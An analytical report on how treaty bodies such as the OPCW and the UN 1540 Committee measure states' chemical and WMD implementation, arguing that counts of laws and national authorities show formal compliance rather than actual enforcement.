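# Measuring treaty capacity-building: laws on paper and enforcement in practice

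## What assisted states are asked to do, and what counts as success

Capacity-building is the training, legal drafting help, equipment and advice a state receives so that it can carry out a treaty. For chemical weapons, the main provider is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty body in The Hague. The UN Security Council's 1540 Committee does related work under a 2004 resolution on keeping chemical, biological and nuclear weapons away from terrorists and other private actors. Both bodies track the laws states have passed and the offices they have set up.

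Formal compliance means having the laws, institutions and reports that a treaty requires. Enforcement means using them, through licensing, checks, inspections, investigations and penalties. A state can have a complete law and a dedicated office and still never check anything. People judging whether help to an assisted state (one that receives capacity-building) has worked want to know about enforcement, but most published figures measure formal compliance.

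An international agreement on advanced AI would depend on states knowing which data centres and developers operate on their territory and checking what they do. Many states would need help with this, and counting their AI laws and AI offices would not show whether the help had worked.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since April 1997, and by September 2025 only four states were not party to it, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference. Most members never had chemical weapons to destroy, so for them the treaty is mainly about domestic law and the chemical industry. The relevant duties are in Articles VI and VII of the OPCW's published text.

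Article VII requires each state to forbid everyone on its territory from doing what the treaty forbids the state to do. The state must make violations a crime, including those its nationals commit abroad. It must also name a national authority, the office that deals with the OPCW and other member states, and tell the OPCW what legal and administrative measures it has taken. Each state decides how large this office is, and the OPCW accepts that one or two people in an existing ministry can be enough for a country with little or no chemical industry to declare.

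Article VI is harder to carry out, because toxic chemicals have ordinary uses. States keep the right to make, trade and use them for peaceful purposes, but must ensure that nobody under their jurisdiction uses them for anything else. The treaty sorts the chemicals of concern into three lists. Schedule 1 covers agents with little or no peaceful purpose, Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some legitimate uses but no large commercial production, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Within 30 days of joining, and every year after that, each state sends the OPCW a declaration listing the relevant facilities, materials and transfers on its territory. It must also let OPCW inspectors into the facilities.

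The state and the OPCW therefore divide the work. Companies report to the national authority, which compiles the declaration, and OPCW inspectors visit industrial sites to check its accuracy. Licensing, customs control and prosecution remain the state's responsibility, often handled by ministries and police forces that the national authority can only coordinate. According to the statement of reasons for India's chemical weapons law, reproduced by Indian Kanoon, India's national authority is to check declarations for accuracy, consistency and completeness, as well as collect data and coordinate OPCW inspections. This is a broader role than most descriptions give a national authority.

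A declaration's completeness matters most, because the OPCW's regular inspections go to declared sites. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection in another member state, but none has ever done so. The state's own officials therefore have to find any plant missing from the declaration, and they could realistically overlook one. CBW Events' *National implementation at WG6* (2025), a report on talks about the biological weapons treaty, notes that past illicit trading networks included companies whose activities were unknown to their host governments.

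### Hosted inspections and national inspections

A state hosts an inspection when an OPCW team visits a factory, and carries one out when its own officials visit. Evaluators can easily confuse the two, because both take place on the state's territory and sometimes in the same plant.

A hosted inspection is evidence that the state had something to declare, declared it and let the inspectors in, usually with an official escorting them. It is weak evidence of whether that official could have found a problem alone. The OPCW had conducted 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 member states by the end of August 2025, but none of them is in itself an act of national enforcement. Hosting does have indirect value. CBW Events reports the argument that routine international visits encourage governments to keep their declarations accurate, and that governments have less incentive to be rigorous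 at home without them. Even if the visits do encourage national checking, somebody still has to find out whether it happens.

The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementation Framework* (2019) gives national authorities a checklist that separates obligations from best practices. Receiving OPCW inspections and preparing industry for them are obligations. Organising national inspections is a best practice, intended to share expertise, help firms with declarations, ensure adequate security and prepare for possible OPCW visits. These purposes have more to do with preparation than with finding violations. Comparing declarations with other sources to find discrepancies is also only a best practice, as is using all available data to identify activities that should have been declared.

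The checklist does list some enforcement measures as obligatory, notably criminal penalties and trade controls on scheduled chemicals. But it is guidance, and it states that only the treaty and the decisions made under it are authoritative. Arguably, a state cannot "ensure" peaceful use, as Article VI requires, without checking, but none of the listed obligations mentions inspection by the state's own officials.

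Many states give themselves the power anyway. Botswana Laws' *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)* has a part on inspections and enforcement, with sections on inspectors, powers of entry and search, and police officers who may exercise an inspector's powers. The Act allows officials to enter a plant, but finding out whether any of them has ever done so requires asking in Botswana.

### Resolution 1540

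The Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540 (2004)* under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so its decisions bind every UN member, including those outside the weapons treaties. The resolution deals with non-state actors, meaning people or entities not acting under any state's lawful authority. States must not support their efforts to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them. States must also "adopt and enforce" laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, move or use these weapons, or to help or finance others who try. Finally, states must maintain domestic controls to account for, secure and physically protect sensitive materials, police borders, and regulate exports and trans-shipment, with penalties for violations.

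Because the resolution's wording includes "enforce", a state that passes a law and never applies it has not done what the resolution requires. The 1540 Committee, which consists of the members of the Security Council and reports to the Council on implementation, is poorly placed to notice. The resolution gives it no inspectors and no right of entry, so it depends heavily on what governments send. The Council *decides* that states shall have controls but only *calls upon* them to report. The 1540 Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting* leave format and content to each state and make information about effective practices voluntary. The Committee records each state's measures in a table called the 1540 matrix.

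The resolution also invites states to help others that lack "legal and regulatory infrastructure, implementation experience and/or resources". A drafting adviser can supply the legal infrastructure in a few months, but a new statute doesn't provide experience or money for running costs.

### From inputs to impact

Aid evaluators commonly describe a programme as a chain. Inputs are the money and people it uses, outputs are what it directly produces, outcomes are changes in what the recipients do, and impact is the change in the world that the programme was funded to bring about.

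Thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical that manufacturers use in inks and dyes, is also a precursor of mustard gas. In an invented case, the OPCW sends two trainers to a port for a week and pays for a handheld analyser (inputs). Thirty customs officers complete the course, and the trade ministry issues a regulation requiring a licence to import thiodiglycol (outputs). Some months later, an officer stops a consignment of drums labelled as ink solvent, tests one, looks up the licence and finds that the importer has brought in twice the permitted quantity. The national authority sends someone to the warehouse to count the drums (outcomes). A customer who wanted the surplus to make mustard gas does not get it (impact).

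The chain can break at any point. The ministry may transfer the trained officers to another post, nobody may give the port a list of licence holders, or the checks may become so predictable that smugglers use a different crossing. Evidence also becomes scarcer further along the chain. Invoices and attendance sheets document the inputs, and anyone can count certificates and regulations, but checks leave a record only if officers write down what they did. A prevented violation leaves almost no record, and a year without seizures is as likely at a port with no violations as at one where nobody checks. A practical reason to judge assistance by its outcomes, the checks carried out, is that they are the furthest point along the chain that an outsider can usually hope to observe.

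The OPCW's framework asks national authorities to plan for concrete results at both output and outcome level, and it calls a proposal for monitoring and evaluation essential. But it leaves the choice of indicators to them. Its action plan template has columns for the action, the responsible agency, the partners, the budget, the timeframe and whether the action is complete, but none for what the action achieved.

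### Why treaty bodies count laws

Counting laws is more practical than assessing enforcement. Article VII already obliges states to tell the OPCW about their legislation, so a lawyer can assess it remotely. Assessing enforcement would need travel, access to files, and officials willing to talk about cases that went wrong.

Laws are also easy to compare. The OPCW has a standard list, called the initial measures, of the minimum it looks for in a member's legislation, even if the member has no chemical weapons or declarable plants. The list covers definitions; controls on scheduled and toxic chemicals, with reporting of transfers; prohibited activities; penalties; application of the criminal law to nationals abroad; a legal basis for regulations; and the establishment of a national authority. A reviewer can mark each item as present or absent for any member. The results can be summarized in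 a sentence, as when the OPCW told the 2025 UN conference that 14 of its 24 member countries had comprehensive legislation.

Governments also tolerate this kind of scrutiny, because it concerns published texts. But a treaty body that reported a customs service for not opening containers would be accusing one of the states it answers to.

A better reason than convenience for counting legislation is that prosecution needs a law. A court cannot convict a trader of something that no statute forbids, and a trader can turn away an inspector who has no legal power of entry. Where a state has no legislation at all, the count identifies a real gap, and a treaty body is right to want it closed. The count becomes less useful as more states pass legislation. The OPCW notes that its training has gradually moved from drafting legislation towards laboratory analysis and customs, which suggests that its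 staff see the remaining difficulties there.

### Form without function

CBW Events attributes governments' failure to use the laws they pass to a shortage of money for enforcement. Research on development aid offers a less innocent explanation. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) describes isomorphic mimicry, in which a public body survives by adopting the outward form of successful institutions elsewhere, which hides the fact that it does not perform their function. The term came through the sociology of organisations from biology, where a harmless species may survive by resembling a dangerous one.

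An organisation can earn legitimacy and support by showing results, or by pointing out that it has adopted what experts regard as best practice. If donors and superiors reward the adoption of best practice, staff have little reason to attempt the slower and riskier work of getting results. The country can then go on reforming for decades without becoming more capable, which the three call a capability trap. They think donors are partly responsible. In a passage quoted in Devpolicy's *Confronting capability traps*, they observe that agencies find it more attractive to measure inputs and reforms undertaken.

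Their evidence consists of three cases and some cross-national data:

- In Mozambique, a donor framework for scoring public finances gave an average of B to the indicators of laws and formal systems, and an average of C to those of practice. Officials complained that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.
- In the Solomon Islands, an assistance mission built a courthouse that saw use twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases grew.
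- In India, researchers found in 1996 that 48 percent of rural teachers in the states they surveyed were absent. A national programme then expanded budgets, buildings, hiring and training. Enrolment rose, and a return visit in 2008 found absence, on preliminary figures, at 48 percent.

The cross-national analysis scored countries on a scale from Somalia (1) to Singapore (10) and calculated the fastest each could have risen since independence. Myanmar, at 2.5, had gained at most 1.5 points in sixty years, and at that pace would need another 300 years to reach Singapore's level. Across three such indicators, the fifteen weakest states would need an average of 672 years.

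Some of these findings are stronger evidence than others. The long horizons are straight-line extrapolations of subjective ratings, and they show that progress is slow but not that mimicry is the reason. The gap between law and practice in Mozambique is a single grade, and practice may well trail law in rich countries too. The Indian case is the most useful here, because the researchers measured the same behaviour before and after a large programme and found that outputs grew but the outcome did not change. *Overcoming the limits of institutional reform in Uganda* (Andrews and Bategeka, 2013) reports that Uganda's laws rank among the best in Africa but often go unimplemented, in fields from procurement to anti-corruption.

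Philipp Krause, of the Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank, replied in 2013 that imitation has a better record than this suggests. Meiji Japan copied its postal system from Britain, its police from France and its army from Prussia, and made them work. Swedish officials reformed their budget process in the 1990s partly because an index of formal budget rules had placed Sweden near Italy. The Swedish case is a problem for critics of counting because a ranking of rules on paper seems to have helped bring about a real reform.

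Krause objects to treating all copying as one thing. Some governments copy and adapt. Others adopt a form insincerely because money depends on it, which he regards as a rational response to a target. For him, the harmful case is "institutional ventriloquism", where outside consultants write and run the reforms of a state too fragmented to have intentions of its own. Yanguas (2017), in *Varieties of state-building in Africa*, likewise warns against blanket statements about mimicry. He found that Uganda's government introduced highly visible reforms to secure donor funding so long as they did not threaten the ruling coalition, whereas Rwanda's regime protected reforms that served its legitimacy at home.

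Krause's distinction seems right, and it makes the assessor's work harder. A chemical weapons law copied almost word for word from an OPCW model could come from any of his three situations, and an assessor could not tell which from the text. None of this research concerned weapons treaties, where inactivity can be harder to interpret than in schools or courts. India's rural schools had pupils to teach, but a national authority in a country with no declarable plants and hardly any trade in scheduled chemicals may have very little to inspect. An assessor would need to know what there was to inspect before drawing conclusions from the authority's inactivity.

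## What the OPCW's count of laws and national authorities shows

Each year the OPCW counts the member states that have passed laws and named national authorities to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 166 of its 193 members had implementing legislation on 31 July 2025, and 130 of them had laws covering all the initial measures. Someone judging whether legal assistance to a particular state worked will probably start with these figures, but their reliability depends on how OPCW staff arrive at them.

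### How the OPCW sorts its members

In March the OPCW's secretariat sends every member a diplomatic note asking for updates on its laws, with two tables to fill in. The first covers the initial measures, and the second covers additional measures for states that have chemical weapons or declarable chemical plants. The secretariat compares each reply with what the state reported in earlier years, asks about contradictions, and places the state in one of three groups: legislation covering all initial measures, legislation covering some of them, or no legislation. The last group includes states that have sent no information about their laws, so some of them may have laws that the OPCW doesn't know about.

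Member states agreed on the present criteria in 2013, because they considered the old ones obsolete and ineffective. Some of the seven initial measures ask for more than their short names suggest:

- The law should define chemical weapons, toxic chemicals, precursors and permitted purposes as the treaty does.
- The government should be able to collect the import and export data on scheduled chemicals that its declarations require, and to punish traders who withhold them.
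- The prohibitions should apply the treaty's general ban to people and companies. They should also include narrower rules, such as the one against exporting Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member without an assurance about their use.
- Criminal penalties should apply to breaches of the general ban and of the narrower rules.

Deciding whether a law meets these standards takes some judgement. Some states deal with chemical weapons in a general penal code, which is not a natural place for a list of chemical definitions. Others have a clause giving treaty terms the same meaning in domestic law as in the treaty. If a state has neither the definitions nor such a clause, the staff ask it to explain how its courts would treat the terms, and decide whether the explanation is good enough.

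The additional measures concern industry. A state with declarable plants needs rules that let it obtain production figures from companies, license any plant making Schedule 1 chemicals, give OPCW inspectors access to sites, require plant staff to help them, and protect confidential business information. The OPCW counts 126 states that have adopted "one or more" of these measures, so a single confidentiality rule is enough for a state to be counted. The count also includes states that have reported no declarable plants, while some states with plants have not reported any measures. The overview does not give the number of states with declarable plants, so readers cannot work out what share of the states that need these rules have them.

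### The figures since 2013

The OPCW publishes each year's figures beside those for 2013, the first year of the new criteria.

| Number of states with | 2013 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any implementing legislation | 142 | 164 | 166 |
| Legislation covering all initial measures | 107 | 128 | 130 |
| Legislation covering some initial measures | 35 | 36 | 36 |
| No legislation, or none reported | 47 | 29 | 27 |
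| A full legal basis for regulations | 95 | 140 | 142 |
| Full rules for reporting Schedule 2 transfers | 98 | 132 | 133 |
| Full licensing of Schedule 1 plants | 93 | 109 | 114 |
| Full powers of access for inspection | 95 | 114 | 118 |
| Texts of some or all laws sent to the OPCW | 130 | 157 | 159 |

Membership grew from 189 to 193 over these years, and the share of members with full coverage rose from 57 to 67 percent. Progress was slow, averaging about two states a year, and uneven across regions. All 23 members in Eastern Europe have laws covering every initial measure, compared with 25 of the 52 in Africa. Of the 27 states with no legislation on record, 16 are African.

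The OPCW notes that 25 of these 27 states have draft laws, but a draft is weak evidence of progress. Some drafts have been stuck for years, and the Gambia, the Niger and Somalia have told the OPCW that they are abandoning theirs and starting again. The reasons states give for delay include elections, staff turnover, competing priorities and disagreements between ministries.

The OPCW's counts of states with criminal penalties are a better guide than the figure of 130 to whether a state could prosecute an offender. The OPCW reports that 150 states have full criminal penalties for breaches of the basic prohibitions. This number is higher because a state can make chemical weapons a crime in its penal code without having rules on transfers or a basis for regulations. Fewer states, 139, have full penalties for breaking the narrower rules on scheduled chemicals, which a trader in ordinary industrial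 chemicals is more likely to break.

The count of national authorities looks the most impressive but is the least informative. Of the OPCW's 193 members, only Somalia has not named an authority. Somalia is also one of the 27 states with no legislation on record, so the other 26 have an authority but, as far as the OPCW knows, no implementing law for it to apply. A government can create an authority by giving an official the title and notifying the OPCW. Because nearly every state now has one, the count can no longer distinguish assisted states that have improved from those that have not.

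The list of chemicals is a more demanding test, because it shows whether a state keeps its law up to date. In 2019 the members agreed to add several groups of chemicals to Schedule 1, including the Novichok nerve agents, and the change took effect in June 2020. Five years later, 82 states had added the changes to their laws and another 12 were doing so. The other 99 had either not acted or not told the OPCW that they had. Some of the 82 did not have to amend their laws, which refer directly to the treaty's list and so change with it. States that copied the list into a statute or regulation have to amend that text.

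Even if all 82 belong to the group with full coverage, at least 48 states in that group have not confirmed that their laws include the new chemicals. In Eastern Europe, where every state has full coverage, only 12 of the 23 had adopted the changes. A state can therefore keep the top classification while its law omits some of the most dangerous chemicals in the treaty.

### How much of the count is current

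The OPCW describes the system as self-reporting. In 2025, 136 states replied to its note, the second-highest number ever. For the other 57, the staff generally left the previous year's classification unchanged. Earlier editions relied on far fewer replies, with only 53 in both 2014 and 2015. The OPCW has most reason to want replies from states with no legislation on record, but these states are the least likely to reply. Only 9 of the 27 answered the 2025 note, although some of the others were in touch with the staff in other ways.

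An annex to the overview gives the year of each state's last update and is the best place to start when assessing a single state. Kiribati and Niue last updated the OPCW in 2010, the Comoros in 2011 and Lesotho in 2012. All four are in the top group, based on information that predates the group's criteria. The classification may well be right, since laws do not expire, and none of these countries has much of a chemical industry. But their status in 2025 is not evidence about assistance they received in the past decade.

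OPCW staff read legal texts as well as recording what governments tell them, and 159 states have sent them at least part of their legislation. Since 166 states report having legislation, at least seven are counted without the OPCW having any text to check. When a state asks for a detailed review, lawyers go through its law provision by provision. Six states submitted texts for this in the year to July 2025. These reviews are meant to help governments improve their laws, so it would be unfair to judge them as audits.

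Because states report on their own laws, the count can also fall without any state repealing one. The number of states with legislation fell from 160 in 2019 to 158 in 2021. Corrections are a likelier cause than fewer replies, because a state that doesn't reply normally keeps its earlier classification. The OPCW finds that some states report less complete laws than they did before, and that some of them amend their answers when its staff query them. It blames this partly on poor record-keeping. An official who takes over without the files may not know what a predecessor reported, or may read the same statute more strictly. Since 2020, states and staff have been able to compare new answers with old ones on an online platform, which makes contradictions easier to spot. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2024), the staff contacted 31 states about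 possible errors before that year's count.

Two of the published series have problems that correction alone doesn't explain. The first is in the 2013 baseline. The OPCW puts 107 states in the top group that year but reports that only 95 had a legal basis for regulations, one of the seven measures required for that group. If 95 is right, at least 12 of the 107 states didn't qualify, and the number with full coverage has grown by at least 35 since 2013, rather than 23.

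The other series is supposed to show how many states have rules for collecting initial declarations from industry. It gives 177 states in 2013 and 159 in 2025. Yet only 142 states had any legislation in 2013. These rules are among the additional measures, and only 126 states had adopted any of those measures in 2025. The series may have included states that only sent an initial declaration, which a government can do without a law. The OPCW does not explain the difference, and without an explanation, the decline can't be taken to mean that 18 states abandoned controls on their chemical industry.

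### Whether the latest increase reflects new laws

Between July 2024 and July 2025, the number of states with legislation rose by two, and so did the number with full coverage. An agency that funded legal assistance that year might want to claim some credit for these increases. The country lists in the two editions show that four states changed category. The Philippines and Samoa went from "some" to "all", while Namibia and Sao Tome and Principe went from "no legislation" to "some".

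The OPCW attributes the change for the Philippines and Samoa to their latest submissions and to its own review of the information it held on their legal frameworks. It also says its closer contact with Pacific governments helped bring about Samoa's update. It does not mention a new statute in either state. This sounds like reclassification, but it does not rule out new laws. Both states had draft legislation pending in 2024, and the Philippines was one of 11 states that sent further legal texts during the following year. A new law therefore seems quite likely in the Philippines and possible in Samoa. The overview does not give the dates of the statutes, which would settle the question.

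The evidence that the other two states passed new laws is weaker. Sao Tome and Principe sent the OPCW the text of a law for the first time, but that doesn't show when parliament passed it. Namibia had sent some texts in earlier years, even though the 2024 edition listed it among the states with no legislation. Both governments were still working with OPCW lawyers on drafts in 2025, so it is plausible that the staff were counting older provisions.

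The assistance may still have been useful, since finding out what law a country already has can be a sensible first step towards improving it. But an increase of two in the count could reflect two new acts of parliament, two officials learning about existing laws, or one of each, so an evaluator has to find the new law itself before crediting a programme with it.

### What the overview leaves out

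Even an accurate, current count would describe only legal powers. The overview contains no figures on the use of any of the powers below.

| What the OPCW counts | States in 2025 | What an evaluator would need as well |
|---|---|---|
| Full powers of access for inspection | 118 | Inspections by the state's own officials, and their findings |
| Full licensing of Schedule 1 plants | 114 | Licences requested, refused and withdrawn |
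| Full penalties for the basic prohibitions | 150 | Investigations, prosecutions and convictions |
| A national authority | 192 | Its staff and budget |

The figure for access is especially easy to misread. The OPCW describes the requirement as letting OPCW inspectors into the relevant plants and ensuring that operators help them. A state could meet it with a law that only allows national officials to accompany those inspectors. The 118 states therefore have the legal basis for hosting an inspection, but finding out how many also let national inspectors visit a plant on their own initiative would require reading the individual laws.

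The OPCW's grouping of states by their legislation would also look strange as a ranking of enforcement. Sudan and Yemen, both divided by civil war, are in the group whose laws cover all initial measures, while Iceland is in the group whose laws cover some. The OPCW is classifying statutes, which can remain in force after the ministry meant to apply them has collapsed, so these placements are not mistakes. But they don't show which country's customs service would be more likely to find a hidden shipment of precursors.

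The overview contains some indirect evidence about capacity. Several governments told the OPCW that they struggle even to complete the matrices because they lack staff, expertise or records. Some do not know all of their own laws on chemical weapons, and ministries do not always tell the national authority when they change the rules. An authority that cannot list the laws it is responsible for probably inspects few factories under them. This may be the overview's most useful information on enforcement, but it is of little help in assessing a particular state because the OPCW does not name the states concerned.

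The OPCW's figures are the wrong evidence for a donor to use in judging enforcement, but the OPCW's staff are not to blame for that, because they are doing what its members asked for. Article VII requires states to report the "legislative and administrative measures" they have taken, and in a 2009 decision, C-14/DEC.12, the members invited the secretariat to report every year on how far states had implemented that article. They did not ask it to audit police forces or customs services. The secretariat has also done more than tabulate answers, since it follows up contradictions and reads legal texts.

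The mandate may also allow broader questions than the current matrices include. Appointing inspectors and giving them a budget are administrative measures in the ordinary sense of the term. In 2013 a review conference of the members asked for a "comprehensive and objective analysis" of national implementation, partly to help plan assistance. Asking states how many national inspections they carried out in the past year would seem to fit that request without any change to the treaty. Governments might refuse to answer, and those that answered would be reporting on themselves, as they do now, but a reported zero would still give the OPCW something to follow up. Outside the overview, some evidence of day-to-day work already exists in the dates of states' declarations and in discrepancies between the transfers they declare.

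Outside organisations have also asked for more, mostly more law. In a statement published by the OPCW (2025), the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre (VERTIC), a London group that helps governments draft treaty legislation, and the African Center for Science and International Security (AFRICSIS) treat the initial measures as a minimum. They want states to add controls on exports, imports and other transfers, rules on chemical safety and security, and oversight of dual-use research, which could serve both peaceful and hostile purposes. The OPCW has also been working with experts to collect best practices for chemical security laws, and in June 2025 it held a workshop for six states in and around Central Asia on strengthening and enforcing such laws.

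These additions would address a weakness in the initial measures, which the OPCW designed for states without declarable industry. A country with no declarable plants can still be a convenient place to tranship chemicals or steal them from a warehouse.

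## What the 1540 Committee's matrices record

The Security Council's 1540 Committee keeps a more detailed record of national laws than the OPCW does. Its table for each UN member, the 1540 matrix, has a column for enforcement, but that column covers penalties that exist in law, not inspections.

### How experts compile a matrix

The Committee has used matrices since early 2005 as its main way of organising information about states, according to *1540 Matrices*, a page on its website. Its Group of Experts drafts each matrix, starting with the government's reports to the Committee and adding other official information, including what the government has told other international organisations. The experts then send the draft to the state for comment. The Committee approves the matrix once the state and the experts agree on its contents, and publishes it only if the state consents.

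This process includes no inspections. The experts visit some states by invitation, but they go to talk with officials about reports, matrices and assistance. A matrix is therefore best read as an agreed summary of official sources.

In some fields the experts enter one of four responses, which the Committee defines quite narrowly.

| Entry | What it means | What a reader can't infer |
|---|---|---|
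| X | The state has taken relevant steps, or has cited a law or government practice as evidence of them | That the state fully meets the obligation |
| ? | The references are incomplete or may not be directly relevant | That the state has no such measure |
| NA | The state has specified, through legally binding instruments, that it has no related materials or facilities | That nobody could move such materials through its ports |
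| Blank | The Committee has too little information for an X or a question mark | That the state has no such measure |

The definition of an X includes "executive behaviour" as possible evidence, so the experts could enter one for something officials regularly do, but they could also enter one for a law that nobody uses. A reader has to check the source cited beside the X to tell which it records.

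### What the enforcement column contains

One matrix published by the United Nations covers a member of the Southern African Development Community. Its table on prohibited activities has columns headed "National legal framework" and "Enforcement: civil/criminal penalties and others". The table opens with the question of whether national legislation prohibits people or entities from engaging in the listed activities.

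An older United Nations form, based on a report that Uruguay sent in December 2004, clarifies the second column. It has a separate table for each type of weapon, with rows for activities such as transporting, transferring or using the weapon and acting as an accomplice. A "yes" in the penalties column requires a source document. One entry on biological weapons cites a decree-law and a page of Uruguay's own report. The form shows where to find the law, but not whether a prosecutor has ever charged anyone under it.

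The same problem arises with export controls, which resolution 1540 also requires. In a hypothetical case, an assisted state passes an export control act with help from a foreign legal adviser. The matrix entries for this case follow the Committee's definition of an X.

| Measure | What could support an X | What a reader would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for sensitive exports | A section of the act | How many licences officials have granted and refused |
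| List of controlled goods | A schedule to the act | Whether customs officers can recognise the goods |
| Licensing office | The decree that created it | Whether it has staff, or has ever received an application |
| Control of goods in transit | A power in the act to stop cargo | How many containers officers have opened |
| Penalties | A maximum fine and prison term | Whether a court has convicted anyone |

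The state could have all five Xs on the day the act comes into force, before anyone has applied for a licence. Suppose a donor then trains the customs service, and over the next two years officers stop twelve shipments and the licensing office refuses three applications. The state would still have the same five Xs, so the donor would learn almost nothing about whether the training worked by comparing the matrices from before and after it. If the government later closes the licensing office, the entries can remain until someone reports the change.

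A matrix is more useful at the start of an evaluation. An evaluator can take the title of the act and the relevant section from it and ask the licensing office for its decisions under that section. The evaluator can also ask about empty rows, since the state may have a law that the experts never saw.

### Adding up the entries

The Committee states that the matrices are "not a tool for measuring compliance". It uses them to plan technical assistance and discuss implementation with governments, and a list of known and missing laws suits both purposes. The disclaimer matters because critics have accused the Committee's reporting system of promoting "paper compliance". The International Peace Institute's *Expert Group of the 1540 Committee*, an entry in a guide to UN counterterrorism bodies, links this criticism to the Committee's limited ability to monitor how states carry out and enforce their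 laws.

The criticism is a fair description of what the system measures, but the fault lies mainly with people who add up the Xs in the matrices and treat the total as a score. Such a total gives an X for a control list the same weight as an X for the office that is supposed to apply it. States also decide for themselves which controls are "appropriate" and "effective", and the Committee sets no specific standards, so two states can have an X in the same row for very different arrangements.

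Changes in a total are also hard to interpret. The total can rise because officials find old laws that nobody had reported, as with the OPCW's count. The Committee has also changed the template. The International Peace Institute describes an early version with 382 fields, which some governments found too complex. The Committee approved shorter versions in 2013 and 2017, so anyone comparing totals across those years would first have to match the old fields to the new ones.

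The Committee's chair said in a statement published by the United Nations that the updated matrices showed that "some gaps remain". This seems a reasonable use of the matrices. If the experts have searched for a law and the government has had a chance to point one out, a remaining blank is decent evidence of a gap. Inferring that a state with few blanks has effective controls would be much harder to justify.

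Some officials who run these systems also want to assess more than laws. *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, reports on a forum that Japan and the Philippines held in Manila in March 2026. Officials there repeatedly said that the effectiveness of trade controls could no longer be measured by licensing procedures and control lists alone. They wanted to know how early a system identified risks and how well institutions had adopted internal compliance procedures.

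### The comprehensive reviews

From time to time the Security Council has the Committee review how all states are implementing the resolution. The 2009 review stated that "effective implementation means enforcing the law, not just adopting it". It recommended more outreach, including country visits, and better help with finding technical and legal assistance.

The next review relevant to the Committee's present mandate ended in 2022. The Committee held open consultations with states and international organisations, and civil society groups took part informally. Besides national implementation, it examined its own outreach, cooperation with other bodies and role in matching states that need assistance with those that offer it. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2023) reported steady progress but called full implementation a "long-term task".

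A statement from the 1540 Committee (2025) describes the information on individual states as the basis of the review due in 2027. If the 2022 review had the same basis, "steady progress" would mostly mean that the experts had found more relevant measures, so it shouldn't be read as a finding about inspections.

Committee members also had to negotiate the wording of the final report. Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, wrote in its *November 2022 Monthly Forecast* (2022) that the main issue for the Council was how to respond to the review's findings to improve implementation. Members were concerned that advances in science, technology and commerce were increasing proliferation risks. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022) describes difficult talks on the report, which overlapped with talks on renewing the Committee's mandate and involved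 many of the same disputes. Russia proposed a rival text on the mandate but withdrew it. The Council then extended the mandate to November 2032 and asked for two more reviews. Because all members of a divided Council must accept the report, it is unlikely to name a state whose customs officers fail to enforce the law.

The Committee's other published figures mostly describe contact between governments and the UN:

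- By March 2023, 185 states had submitted a first report, and eight had not. The total was still 185 in March 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026).
- The number of states with a national point of contact for the resolution rose from 142 to 157 over the same three years.
- By March 2023, 38 states had submitted voluntary action plans, three more than a year earlier, and states had held seven peer reviews of one another's practices.
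- In 2022 the Committee received no new requests for assistance that required it to find a provider, compared with four in 2021.

Only 59 states submitted their first reports by the original deadline in October 2004. Nearly all states have now submitted one, so the count is no longer informative, and the same is true of the OPCW's count of national authorities. An action plan takes more work to prepare than a first report. Costa Rica's second workshop on its plan, in April 2026, brought together more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions. The Committee's count of action plans will rise by one when Costa Rica submits its plan, whether or not the ministries carry it out.

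States may still have needed help in 2022 even though they made no new requests. Governments can approach donors directly, and some may doubt that a request to the Committee will lead to anything. UNODA reports that organisations helping Latin American and Caribbean states with the resolution were still working through pending requests from the region when they met in Washington in February 2026. The following month, Security Council members complained that developing countries had limited access to technical assistance.

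In December 2025, the Committee agreed on how to conduct its next review, which is due by December 2027, and invited states to send new information for their matrices by the end of May 2026. But in March 2026 it had no chair, and only six of its nine expert posts were filled. Each expert therefore had about 32 of the 193 matrices to maintain instead of 21. The larger workload will probably make it harder to check old entries, and even harder to find out whether officials are using the laws.

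Council members also disagree about how much freedom the experts should have. The experts' proposals need the Committee's approval, and any member can object. According to Security Council Report, the United States wants less oversight of the experts, while Russia insists on strict direction. In November 2025 the United States complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings. Because evidence of executive behaviour can already support an X in a matrix, the experts might be able to ask for inspection and licensing records without a new template. They would still need the Committee's permission to ask, and governments would have to answer.

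### Rankings that score enforcement separately

The Committee is cautious about judging effectiveness, which leaves room for outsiders to do so. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2024) note in *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* that no international measure requires an independent evaluation of the world's strategic trade controls, the rules on trade in goods useful for weapons. Their index, from the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, ranks 200 countries and territories on 104 indicators. These mainly concern nuclear trade, but some also cover missiles and other weapons. The weighted scores, grouped under five headings, add up to a maximum of 1,300 points.

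| Heading | Maximum points | Average share of points achieved |
|---|---|---|
| International commitment | 100 | 58% |
| Legislation | 200 | 63% |
| Ability to monitor and detect trade | 200 | 54% |
| Ability to prevent proliferation financing | 400 | 30% |
| Adequacy of enforcement | 400 | 42% |

The weights prevent a state from getting a high score for its laws alone. A state with full marks for commitment and legislation but nothing else would have 300 points, or 23 percent of the total. States average lower on enforcement than on legislation, which fits the suspicion that they find laws easier to pass than to apply. But the gap does not measure how much of the law they apply, because the two headings use different indicators, and harder indicators would produce a lower average.

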